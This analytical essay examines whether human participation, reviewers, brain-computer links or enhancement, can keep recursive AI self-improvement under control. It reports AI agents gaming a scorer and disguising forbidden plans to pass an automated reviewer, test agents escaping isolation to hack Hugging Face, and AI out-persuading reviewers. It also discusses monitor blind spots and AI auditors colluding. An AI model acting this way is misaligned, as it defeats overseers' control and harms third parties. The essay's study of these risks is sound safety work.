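Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded is the most useful case for judging Musk's claim, because the competitor takes in the information before using it. If fingers were the bottleneck, inspecting the cube should take far less time than solving it, but blindfolded solvers divide their time about equally between the two. Zheng and Meister infer that the limit lies somewhere between the senses and the muscles. They call the feeling of having far more to say than we can express "the Musk illusion". We could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if we could do all of them, but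 we do them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead of a direct link.

The number is well known but imprecise. The paper's table gives 13 bits a second for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. That gap probably owes more to different ways of counting than to any difference between listening and talking. A range of 5 to 50 bits a second would be a safer summary, which is still at least 200,000 times less than Bostrom's figure for the eye.

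Other critics object to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with 10 positions each, 10 times a second takes about 465 bits a second. He sells implants, but his point about prosthetic limbs is reasonable, since people want to feel that they are moving an arm themselves and few would be content to order a robot to give them a drink. He also notes that a slow message may need a detailed recording, just as a speed camera has to take a sharp photograph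 to capture the few characters on a number plate.

None of this helps much with AI research, where people contribute ideas and decisions rather than posture. Thought may run faster inside the head than any behaviour reveals, which would matter more. The tests in the table can't rule this out, because each ends with the person doing something, even if only recalling a pack of cards. Jiang regards the question as open. Some evidence against faster inner thought is that chess grandmasters seem to consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could consider a hundred at once would win easily. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't think many thoughts in parallel. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

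### What a faster link would do for a researcher

At 10 bits a second, a person would produce 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, in an eight-hour day. That is equivalent to typing 57,600 words, roughly the length of a short novel. A 100-megabit-per-second home internet connection could send those 36 kilobytes in about three thousandths of a second.

Hardly anyone sends that much. A researcher who writes 2,000 words of instructions to AI agents in a day sends about 10,000 bits, less than 4 per cent of what a fast typist could send. The keyboard is idle for most of the day while the researcher reads, waits or works out what to ask for. By Amdahl's law, if typing takes a fifth of the working day, a link that made it instantaneous would speed up the researcher by at most a quarter.

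The decisions that keep people in the loop need even less capacity. Choosing one of 1,024 research directions conveys 10 bits, and approving a result conveys one. If a reviewer studies a training run's results for a month and then approves the next run, the approval conveys only one bit, so a faster link would barely shorten the month. The reviewer still matters, because information theory measures how surprising a message is, not how valuable it is. The right decision can prevent a year of wasted computing.

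Someone supervising many agents spends more time reading than typing, so a faster route into the brain would be more valuable than a faster route out, if it worked. The model that Luo and colleagues tested wrote about 24 words a second, which is 120 bits a second at 1 bit a character. The fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's table is 45 bits a second. One agent writing continuously is too much for one reader, and companies run thousands. But the reader falls behind in understanding the words, while the eye already has capacity to spare. A summary on an ordinary screen can help with that.

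A link could make more difference to work that consists of quick exchanges. If a mathematician has a small idea every ten seconds and needs another ten to type it in, a link that let a computer check each idea as it occurred could double the pace. It would need to carry only a few bits each way, because the benefit would come from removing the delay. Dictation already provides part of that benefit. One participant in *We have to Upgrade*, an online debate about enhancing people before machines overtake them, thinks that human thinking speed is a tighter limit than communication, because an AI trying to help would understand speech very well. Better AI reduces the need for a high-bandwidth link, because it can work out more of what a person wants from a few words.

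### What the companies have shown

Neuralink has shown that paralysed people can control a cursor with a brain implant about as fast as others use a mouse. This is a large gain for them, but a healthy researcher would gain little speed from the surgery, because they can already use a mouse.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it would join the first funding round of Merge Labs, a new company that takes its name from the same idea as Altman's essay. The founders include the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, along with Altman in a personal capacity. They plan to combine biology, devices and AI to develop safe interfaces with much higher bandwidth. The announcement reports no experimental results.

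Conduit, a company Bashkansky joined in July 2026, wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. It records people's brain activity while they write and trains a model to predict the meaning of what they wrote. Bashkansky forecasts that by 2027, when she looks at a graph and its labels confuse her, an agent will relabel it without her composing an instruction. By 2030 she expects AI companies to train their models to accept encoded thoughts directly, and by 2035 she expects AI to feel like another limb.

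Her evidence is that the similarity in meaning between the model's predictions and the written text rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours recorded. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours brings the same improvement as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so each further improvement of that size takes ten times as many hours. She compares the present stage to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote fluent but unreliable text. Existing consumer devices are a long way behind. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured a headband at 0.32 to 0.47 bits a second, against 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse.

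Conduit does not need to read whole sentences from the brain. Bashkansky compares the brain signal to a weak GPS reading, which can locate a car once the navigation system has the map and the route. If the context leaves only eight plausible requests, 3 bits are enough to pick one. The language model supplies the remaining words, which may not be what the user would have said. In one of Bashkansky's scenes, she is making coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch appointment, and an agent decides to update a graph for it without her choosing or confirming the task. Over a research project, many such guesses would save her time by moving small decisions to the machine.

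Thought-reading of this kind could also collect information that Zheng and Meister's limit does not cover. According to Jiang, better recordings can reveal attention, fatigue, surprise and the signals that accompany errors, none of which the person has to put into words. An interface might detect a researcher's doubt about a result before the researcher mentioned it. This is the best support for McConaghy's claim that a fast link would help keep a machine aligned with its owner. But detecting doubt does not explain what is wrong, and people reject many of their reactions on reflection. If the signals proved useful, a company could train models to predict them and would then need fewer researchers wearing the device.

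### Links as a temporary stage

Some supporters of brain-computer links accept that machines will eventually do all the thinking, but argue that links still matter until then. McConaghy takes this position in his slides, which describe market forces and AI risk pushing people from a mixture of biology and silicon to silicon alone. On this view, a link only needs to keep people competitive for a few years, perhaps long enough to make the later stages go well.

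Brain-computer interfaces can serve as a temporary stage only if they arrive in time. McConaghy's ten-year limit runs out around 2034, and he wants at least millions of people to have interfaces by then. Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026. To reach a million in eight years, it would have to double that number about every six months, and nearly all the later users would have to be healthy people who chose surgery. Headsets could spread much faster, but existing ones carry far less information than a hand on a mouse.

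Brain-computer links might affect an intelligence explosion without mass adoption, since a few hundred researchers at the leading laboratories could make a difference. They would need a device that was better than a screen, keyboard and microphone for directing AI agents, and no company has demonstrated one. They would also need it soon. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and even if that slips by several years, an implant that enhanced healthy people would have to get through clinical trials before then. Participants in *We have to Upgrade* argue that large gains in adults are hard to achieve because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development. They also argue that giving a powerful AI the ability to write to people's brains would be reckless unless those people already had reason to trust it.

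The same debate suggests that the leaders of the United States and China might each use an interface to prove that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. This would not require anyone to think faster and would take very little bandwidth, but the readings would have to be far more reliable than those of any decoder so far, and both governments would have to trust the device.

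## How human participation could keep the process under control

People could make an intelligence explosion safer even if they added nothing to its speed or quality. The safety case for hybrid systems rests on four claims. Having people carry out some of the steps slows the process, which gives them time to notice errors. People can also block a step. They bring their own aims, which nobody has to program. Finally, a machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them.

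Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee any of these benefits. A tired reviewer who approves everything only slows the process a little. Some of the benefits may also be available without people, since a timer can impose a delay.

### Time to notice errors

Suppose a new AI system has a fault that appears only after six weeks of use. If each round of improvement takes a month, the system's owner will have built one successor and started on a second by then. If each round takes a day, the owner will have built 42 successors, all of which may have inherited the fault.

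Recent experience suggests that such surprises are likely. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that leading models have failed in several new ways over the past two years, and that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them. One is "self-jailbreaking", in which a reasoning model reasons its way around its safety training. If developers can't list the faults in advance, they have to find them by watching the models, which takes time.

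But a delay reveals faults only if somebody uses the system in ways that bring them out, and a system that behaves well only during tests would pass no matter how long the tests lasted. The delay also doesn't have to come from human slowness. A government could require every model to spend a month in limited use before it helped to design a successor, and machines could do much of the monitoring. Human slowness is a poor substitute for such a rule, because people may spend half the month waiting for a meeting instead of testing the system. Its one advantage is that nobody has to enforce it while the work still needs people. That protection weakens as companies automate the human steps and the loop speeds up.

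### Co-improvement and the power to refuse

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself and instead build AI that does research with people. They call this co-improvement. People and AI systems would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, and each would make the other more capable. Models became good at coding partly because developers worked hard on coding, so Weston and Foerster propose new benchmarks and training data for research collaboration. They expect co-improvement to be faster than full automation, because AI is not yet ready to do research alone, and safer, because people could steer at each step.

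For example, a team might notice that its model gives up too early on long proofs. The model suggests six causes, and the team rules out two that it has already tested. The team and the model design an experiment, the model runs it, and the new training method raises the score. But while reading individual cases, a researcher sees that the model has started to hide its failed attempts, and she rejects the method. A loop that checked only the score would have used the method to train the next model.

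Weston and Foerster argue for this approach but report no experiment comparing it with automation. Their claim about speed will also stop being true if their forecast is right, because they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. They expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, yet they want people to remain "always a necessary" part of decisions. By their forecast, AI will eventually not need human help, so people would be necessary only because a rule required their involvement.

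They are also optimistic that more capable models will be safer. They argue that users can trick today's models into breaking their rules because the models do not recognize the trick. That may explain some failures, but self-jailbreaking is evidence against their optimism because it happens in models that reason.

The case for steering does not depend on this optimism. Weston and Foerster quote supporters of AI that learns on its own from experience, who concede that it gives "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". A person who takes part in every round has many such opportunities, and some people use them, as did the researchers who rejected the agents' work in Kirgis and colleagues' test. Those researchers, though, knew the questions very well, and nothing depended on their approval.

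Refusing also requires some idea of what would justify going ahead. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group whose task was to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers differed so much because the members were imagining different outcomes. If specialists cannot settle on a standard in two sessions, a reviewer who has to judge a finished model by a deadline will have to improvise one.

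### Approving what nobody can judge

People may keep the power to refuse an AI's proposals long after they lose the ability to use it well. Conitzer describes a process in which AI does all the work and people only approve the steps. At some point they stop understanding the steps, but they let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and he doubts that the judge would ever go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman system's argument about its successor.

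The medical trials give some support to this worry, since physicians in one of them often gave up correct diagnoses when the AI seemed to have sources supporting its answer. But the kidney specialists mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected the AI's answer when it was right. A supervisor who rejects good work will soon face pressure to reject less.

The rate at which reviewers refuse proposals is a poor measure of how well they judge them. A reviewer who turned down one proposal in fifty at random would still approve 98 per cent of the dangerous ones. Reviewers improve safety only if they refuse dangerous proposals more often than safe ones, and measuring that requires knowing which proposals were dangerous.

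Conitzer distinguishes three outcomes of a successful explosion, each of which would put reviewers in a very different position. AI might become a much stronger version of today's systems that still works mainly through computers. It might act directly in the physical world, for example by running factories of robots, but reason in terms that people can follow. Or it might think in concepts that people cannot grasp. Asking us for guidance would then be like asking a dog, which can express a view about dinner but has never been abroad, whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer does not predict this outcome, and says he is not sure who has given it much thought.

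People can turn down a proposal even when they cannot judge it, and a rule against anything that no person understands would keep them in control. But the rule would also block every improvement beyond their understanding, and after enough rounds that might mean all improvements.

Evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes mostly from records of use rather than experiments. In 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Code, its programming agent. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. People may have been letting the agent run for longer, as Tyler predicted. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the same study, adds that experienced users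 more often let the agent act without asking permission, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. The extra interruptions might reflect better supervision, or the longer runs might just contain more to interrupt.

In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the agent did better work for people who understood the subject. These people may also have set clearer tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their supervision. If their understanding is the cause, a company that stops doing a kind of work itself may gradually lose the staff who can supervise that work.

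### Persuading the reviewer

An AI system might persuade a human reviewer to abandon correct doubts about a proposal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested how persuasive AI systems are. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes.

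The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further still. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours using a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did.

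The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to about 51 words and 92 seconds, close to the debaters' averages of 54 words and about 95 seconds. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. A company could put similar limits on what an agent may write to its reviewer. But the agent would still be as persuasive as a coached champion, and shorter arguments may give the reviewer less information. It might be better to let the agent submit only evidence that the reviewer can check, such as test results.

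Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test auditors. Participants in these experiments had no duty to look for mistakes, and policy questions often have no correct answer. Two of the results still suggest that the danger is real. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. The AI could also change what people did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

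### Thirty thousand agents

Even reviewers with perfect judgement would run out of time. Suppose each of the roughly 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's main internal platform raised one decision an hour that took a person a minute to review. Those 30,000 minutes of work every hour would require 500 people reviewing without pause. The company would need 2,100 reviewers working 40-hour weeks to cover nights and weekends, before allowing for holidays.

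The real number is far higher than one decision an hour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. At a minute per decision, the company would need about 22,000 people reviewing at any moment, and even at a second per decision it would need more than 370. Many of these decisions must be trivial, such as opening a file, but somebody or something has to work out which ones are not. The problem extends beyond one company. According to The Next Web, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded roughly a billion code changes in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by mid-2026.

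Reviewers could read a random sample of decisions. In the simple example, checking 1 per cent takes five people instead of 500. They would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a bad habit that occurred 300 times, if they recognised it whenever they saw it. If they recognised it only a third of the time, it would have to occur about 900 times. The sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing a harmful act that an agent commits only once. Even if the act is in the sample, reviewers who read the record afterwards are too late to stop it.

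Sampling is also a slow way to show that harmful acts are very rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A billion decisions could then still include up to a million harmful ones. To lower the limit to one in a million, reviewers would need to read about three million decisions, which would take 50,000 hours at a minute each.

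Anthropic relies mainly on AI for review. Mint describes an automated monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions, which two full-time employees could check in a month. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, so a single employee could spend most of an hour on each.

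This arrangement gives people enough time to think about the 50 cases they read, but machines select those cases. The readers can correct false alarms, but they learn nothing about the harmful acts that the monitors missed. Testers can estimate the misses by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors catch, though this works only for the kinds of fault the testers can think of. If the monitors and the agents run on the same or closely related models, they may also overlook the same things.

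AI review can still improve on human review alone. An automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Those bugs had presumably got past the checks in use at the time, so this would be a real gain, though most of them would still have been missed. Companies could also put more resources into checking. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the part used for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

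Conitzer thinks this kind of help has a limit. If people hand over the whole job of keeping AI aligned, the last alignment work they do is building the system that takes it over. Nobody would be left to correct any mistake in that system. A human reviewer at the end of a long chain of machines is therefore worth having, provided the reviewer sometimes looks at cases the machines did not choose.

### Institutions in which AI systems check one another

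Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas would spread the checking over many institutions. They propose "institutional alignment" as an alternative to training each model on human feedback. They want AI agents to have well-defined roles like those of judge, lawyer and juror, which allow a court to work whoever fills them. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI in the courts might examine whether another branch of government's risk assessment met constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues think regulators without such systems will fall behind, and imagine the American financial regulator sending business-school graduates with spreadsheets to uncover collusion between AI trading platforms.

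The proposal deals with the shortage of reviewers better than any plan in which people check each agent, because the number of auditors can grow with the number of agents. It also gives people work they can still do, such as writing the rules, hearing disputes and replacing an auditor that fails. To hide a dangerous step, a company would have to deceive several organisations with different interests.

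Those organisations would have to be actually independent. If a regulator, a court and a company all used models from the same developer, one hidden fault could affect all three. Two AI systems might also collude rather than report each other if both benefited, much as some human auditors have grown too close to their clients. Just as courts depend on police to enforce their decisions, an AI auditor can stop a training run only if it, or the people it reports to, have the power to cut off the computers.

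Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform its role. That seems to favor giving the judge's role to an AI if it performs the role better than a person. Evans and colleagues want people in the loop so that no intelligence regulates itself, but two independent AI systems that checked each other would arguably meet that requirement without people. The case for a human judge therefore has to rest on something else, such as people's right to decide what happens to them.

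### Keeping the goals on the human side

Cyborgism is an attempt to avoid giving the machine any goals that would need supervision. The cyborg is a person without implants who works very closely with a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this as a way to speed up alignment research. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture coined the term, and a researcher known as Janus wrote an appendix on using language models this way.

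A base model will continue any document in almost any voice, but it has no settled purpose and soon wanders off the subject. The post treats this as an advantage because a person can provide the purpose, though developers usually regard it as a defect and train it away. With a tool called Loom, the user sees several continuations of a text as branches of a tree, cuts off the bad ones and lets the model continue from a good one. The post says the person in the cyborg is "the only one steering", whereas an agent has preferences that are hidden in its network and may influence the work without anyone noticing.

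That phrase is too strong. Choosing one of eight model-generated branches conveys 3 bits, so a user who makes 20 choices on a 500-word page contributes 60 bits. The whole page contains about 2,500 bits, at one bit per character. The choices may matter more than the rest of the text, but the model's training determines which branches appear. If all eight branches contain the same mistaken idea, the user has to recognise the mistake and write something better.

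The post describes several risks of its own proposal. The user's choices are valuable data on how people steer a model, and a developer could train a model on them until it no longer needed the user. Making a tool more useful also tends to mean giving it some of the control. For example, engineers can improve a missile's shape and aim, but they can't predict the wind, and eventually the best improvement is to install a computer that steers. The greatest concern in the post is that people who build more powerful AI would use the same tools to go faster. Since 2023, the leading companies have turned their models into agents that run for hours, which is the development cyborgism was meant to avoid.

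### Enhancing people first

A more radical plan is to make people themselves superintelligent, so that the most capable minds have human aims from the start. Bouchard (2023), in *Biological superintelligence*, argues that this would solve the problems of alignment and control "by avoiding them entirely", if it happened before anyone built artificial general intelligence. She lists four routes: detailed software copies of brains, coarser simulations that capture only enough of a brain's organisation to act intelligently, brain implants, and biotechnology that improves living brains, perhaps by enlarging them.

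An exact copy of a human brain and a coarse simulation of one would both be machines. The copy might keep the values of the person it came from. There is much less reason to expect this of the simulation, because kind people and cruel people have brains with the same general organisation.

Living brains come with human aims, but making one superintelligent means adding something to it or changing it. Engineers who add an AI system still have to align that system, and changing the brain may change the values that made it seem safe. Even a small risk adds up over repeated enhancements. If each round has a 95 per cent chance of leaving a person's values intact, the chance that those values survive ten rounds is about 60 per cent. Someone whose values have shifted may also see the change as an improvement, which makes them a poor judge of whether to continue.

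Unchanged human values would not be enough either, since they include ambition and cruelty. Vinge feared a sinister elite of amplified people, and an enhanced dictator might be very hard to remove. Choosing only trustworthy people for enhancement would help, but somebody would have to choose them, and people who behave well among equals may behave differently once nobody can match them. Making enhancement widely available would prevent one person from getting far ahead, but it would also give many people dangerous abilities, which some would misuse.

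Bostrom makes a more modest case for enhancing people first. In a Q&A published by The Conversation, he called this perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He meant enhancement through genetic engineering and through better institutions that would make people collectively wiser. Enhanced people would be more competent to design and supervise the transition, though they would not keep up with the machines. He wants the developers of the first human-level AI to understand it deeply, and ideally to prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent.

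He also warned that enhancement would speed up AI, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He thought enhancement worthwhile on balance, even if it made the transition come somewhat earlier. If enhancement doubled the pace of research on both AI and its safety, researchers would know as much about safety as before when they reached each level of AI, but legislatures and courts would have half as many years to prepare. Enhancement makes the transition safer only if the improvement in judgement or safety research outweighs the loss of time.

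Timing is a problem for both plans. Seth Herd, commenting on Bouchard's post, thought that neither brain copies nor useful implants would arrive before general AI, and that children with edited genes would grow up too late to help. Bouchard replied that AI would probably take longer than many people on such forums expected. In the three years since then, AI systems have improved enormously while enhancement of healthy adults has hardly begun, which favours Herd's view.

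Bouchard illustrated another danger, specific to implants, with Doctor Octopus, the *Spider-Man 2* character whose mechanical arms run on an AI that takes control of him and turns him evil. Current devices can't do anything like this, but some of the dangers require much less. A program that guesses what its user wants could record an approval that the user never gave. A device that stimulated the brain could make a reviewer calmer or more tired just before a decision, and the reviewer might not notice the cause. People can look away from a screen or ask a colleague to read it too, but they can't do either with a signal inside the head. If a person is kept in the loop as a check on the machine, that person should be able to refuse through a simple channel that the machine does not operate, such as a switch.

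### Machines that need people

The remaining claim is that a machine that depends on people has reason to keep them alive and willing to help. This holds only if the machine has long-term aims and understands what it needs. It might need people to make its chips, repair its power supply or carry out research that it does badly. As long as it needed them, killing or antagonising them would defeat its own plans, even if it didn't care about them.

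An AI's dependence on humans is a weak protection, because the AI would have an equally good reason to end that dependence. A system that needed human technicians could achieve more of its aims with robots that did their work. In the second of Conitzer's outcomes, AI runs robot factories and perhaps builds new ones. Each factory would reduce the AI's need for human labour and its reason to look after people, just as farmers had less reason to look after horses once they could buy tractors.

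Even while AI systems still need people, that need does not put people in charge, just as an employer needs workers but does not have to take orders from them. People also come to need the machines. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on an AI system could not switch it off without harming itself.

A machine would not need everyone's help. Running its data centres might take a few hundred thousand people out of eight billion, and it could offer them money or try to persuade them. A group of technicians who refused to repair it would stop it only if nobody else would do the job.

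## What happens to control without people, and whether competition removes them

Technicians gain leverage from threatening to stop work only while the machines depend on them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that this was still true but might change "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If it does change, AI systems could run the improvement loop without people, though people could still own the systems, monitor them and cut their power.

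### Faults that pass to the next system

While people carry out part of each round, alignment only has to last until their next check. Once developers remove the last human step, each system has to build a successor that behaves as people intend, and that successor has to do the same. A system that is honest and helpful in its own work could still fail by being careless about its successor's aims. Developers therefore have to get alignment right before they remove that last step.

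Suppose each round introduces one new fault, and a checker then removes half of all the faults in the new system, old and new. The number left after each check settles at about one. If the checker removes only a tenth of them, it settles at nine. The number stops growing because the checker has another chance to catch every old fault in each round. Now suppose the checker is the previous system, and it can't recognise any fault it shares with the new one. It still removes half of the new faults, but those it misses pass to every later system. After 50 rounds there are about 25, and the number keeps rising.

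In this example the checker must not share the system's faults, but it does not have to be human. Another company's model might work, though it may have learned from much of the same text, whereas a person has not gone through the same training.

### Bargaining power

People would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to a whole society without any machine seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable.

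Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending is equal to about 70 per cent. Even very cruel governments have needed their subjects to work, which set some limit on how badly they could treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

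If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, people lose both kinds of influence. They cannot put pressure on a company by striking if it does not need their labor, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but decide less and less of what the economy produces. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not prevent this, because the owners would still have reasons to replace people.

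Hiring at AI companies already provides a small example of this kind of bargaining power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. After a few do so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This works because the companies compete for researchers. If AI systems did the research, a company would lose little when researchers chose a competitor or resigned over safety.

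*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who are losing their incomes would still have votes for some time and might use them to stop the process. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies provide for them, so people can have political influence without being economically necessary. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, in states that still need those workers' taxes. No country has yet had to do without almost all human labour, so there is no precedent for how long voters' influence would last. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for people to lose control, but they don't establish how likely it is.

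Keeping a person in the loop would not be enough to preserve human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how the people in a human-AI team could come to hold distorted beliefs, or value judgements that are not authentically theirs. Such a team might still outcompete people working alone because it was faster or more capable. Important work would then drift away from what people value, even though people took part in it.

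### The safety advantages of software

Machines are in some ways easier to make safe than enhanced people. A developer can put the same model through thousands of dangerous situations and restore it to its original state after each one, whereas an enhanced researcher would remember earlier tests and could refuse further ones. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity while it works, and if they find a fault, they can withdraw every copy they control.

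A machine-only process creates no superhuman people, so it avoids the enhanced elite that Vinge feared. The machines' owners could still become very powerful. But a court can order a company to hand over its computers, while removing an enhancement from someone's brain might injure them.

AI systems may also be able to do some of the safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, saying things the model knows to be false, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

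For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The rules banned them from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

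The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. An agent could not do well by improving on one test alone. With two tests, for example, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give a mean of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3.

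For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains carried over.

They also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking the lead after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. However, each researcher had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

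A second experiment is more informative about whether the agents needed people. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers' ideas had no detectable benefit.

People had already chosen the ten faults, though, and decided how to measure them. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise. The study cannot show how agents would deal with a fault nobody has discovered, or with research whose results people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than ability.

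In a preliminary experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Over about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65 per cent. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. A machine-only loop would need results like this, because each system would have to align one more capable than itself. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit.

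The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor that read their work, including their written reasoning, helped uncover 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The researchers could read the agents' reasoning, which no employer can do with human staff, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

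### The Hugging Face incident

Agents in an OpenAI test did far more damage. In July 2026 the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and had made both models less likely to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions, and broke in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports that they also targeted a second company, Modal Labs.

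METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, and OpenAI realized only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible.

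A large group of agents worked together on something nobody had asked for, and their owner found out a week later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the damage was small, but he worries about more capable systems that did not yet exist. He forecasts that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

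The incident is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the agents were attempting hacking problems with reduced safeguards, not designing AI systems. Nobody ran the same test with closer supervision, so we can't tell how much it would have helped. A person who had to approve every connection to another company's computers would probably have refused this one, but better isolation might also have stopped the agents with nobody watching.

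### Whether a company can afford to keep people

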